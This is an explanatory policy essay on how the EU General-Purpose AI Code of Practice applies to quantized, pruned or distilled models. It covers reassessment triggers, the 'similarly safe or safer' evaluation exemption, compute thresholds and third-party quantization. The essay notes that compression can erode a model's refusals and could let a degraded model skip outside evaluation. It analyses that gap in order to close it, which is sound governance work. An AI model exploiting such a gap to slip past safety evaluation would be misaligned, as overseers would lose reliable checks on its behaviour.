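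The European Commission describes the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* as a voluntary tool that providers can use to demonstrate compliance. The Code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines "model" to cover the relevant versions of a model, which in risk assessment include versions that are "used widely". A compressed version served to most users would seem to qualify, although the chapter doesn't mention quantization, pruning or compression. Signatories also have to describe the versions they release and any differences in their risks and safeguards.

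Whether the provider must repeat the full assessment depends on whether compression undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable, for example by materially changing the model's "propensities" (its tendencies to behave in certain ways). If a deliberate change to the model triggers a new assessment, the provider must complete it before releasing the changed version. But a provider can't know whether compression has materially changed the model's refusals without testing them. The Code partly solves this by requiring lighter evaluations at trigger points that each provider defines. A provider could make every compression a trigger point, but the chapter doesn't require it to.

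Another provision could let a compressed model through too easily. Samwald and colleagues allow providers to skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. One condition is that its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are no higher, apart from minor or negligible increases. This makes sense when the danger comes from greater capability, but a compressed model will often meet the condition because it is slightly less capable, even if it has also stopped refusing harmful requests. Another condition is that there are no known differences in safeguards or other characteristics that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. A provider that hasn't tested refusals may not know of any such difference, though it would be hard to call the loss of refusals unforeseeable after Kadadekar's results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI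 models, wrote an example *Safety & Security Framework* for the Code. A provider could add a rule for compression to its sections on "safely derived models" and on reassessment after material changes.

The chapter also focuses on the most serious harms. Its compulsory list covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, large cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Providers have to consider other risks, including discrimination, when deciding what else to assess, but if a model starts writing ordinary phishing emails, that might not count as a systemic risk.

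Most models in the compression studies would fall outside the chapter. Training an 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, by a standard estimate of six operations per weight per training token, which is a fourteenth of the threshold. But a developer can't avoid the rules by shrinking a larger model. The computation that went into the original also counts towards the total for a quantized or distilled version, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

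The rules are less clear when someone other than the developer compresses the model, as often happens with open models. The Commission applies "different considerations" when another actor modifies a model, and whether that actor takes on a provider's duties depends partly on how much computation the change used. Quantizing a small model takes minutes, so a volunteer who uploads a 4-bit version would probably not take on those duties. The original developer may not have tested that version either, so the company that deploys it would have to run the comparison itself.
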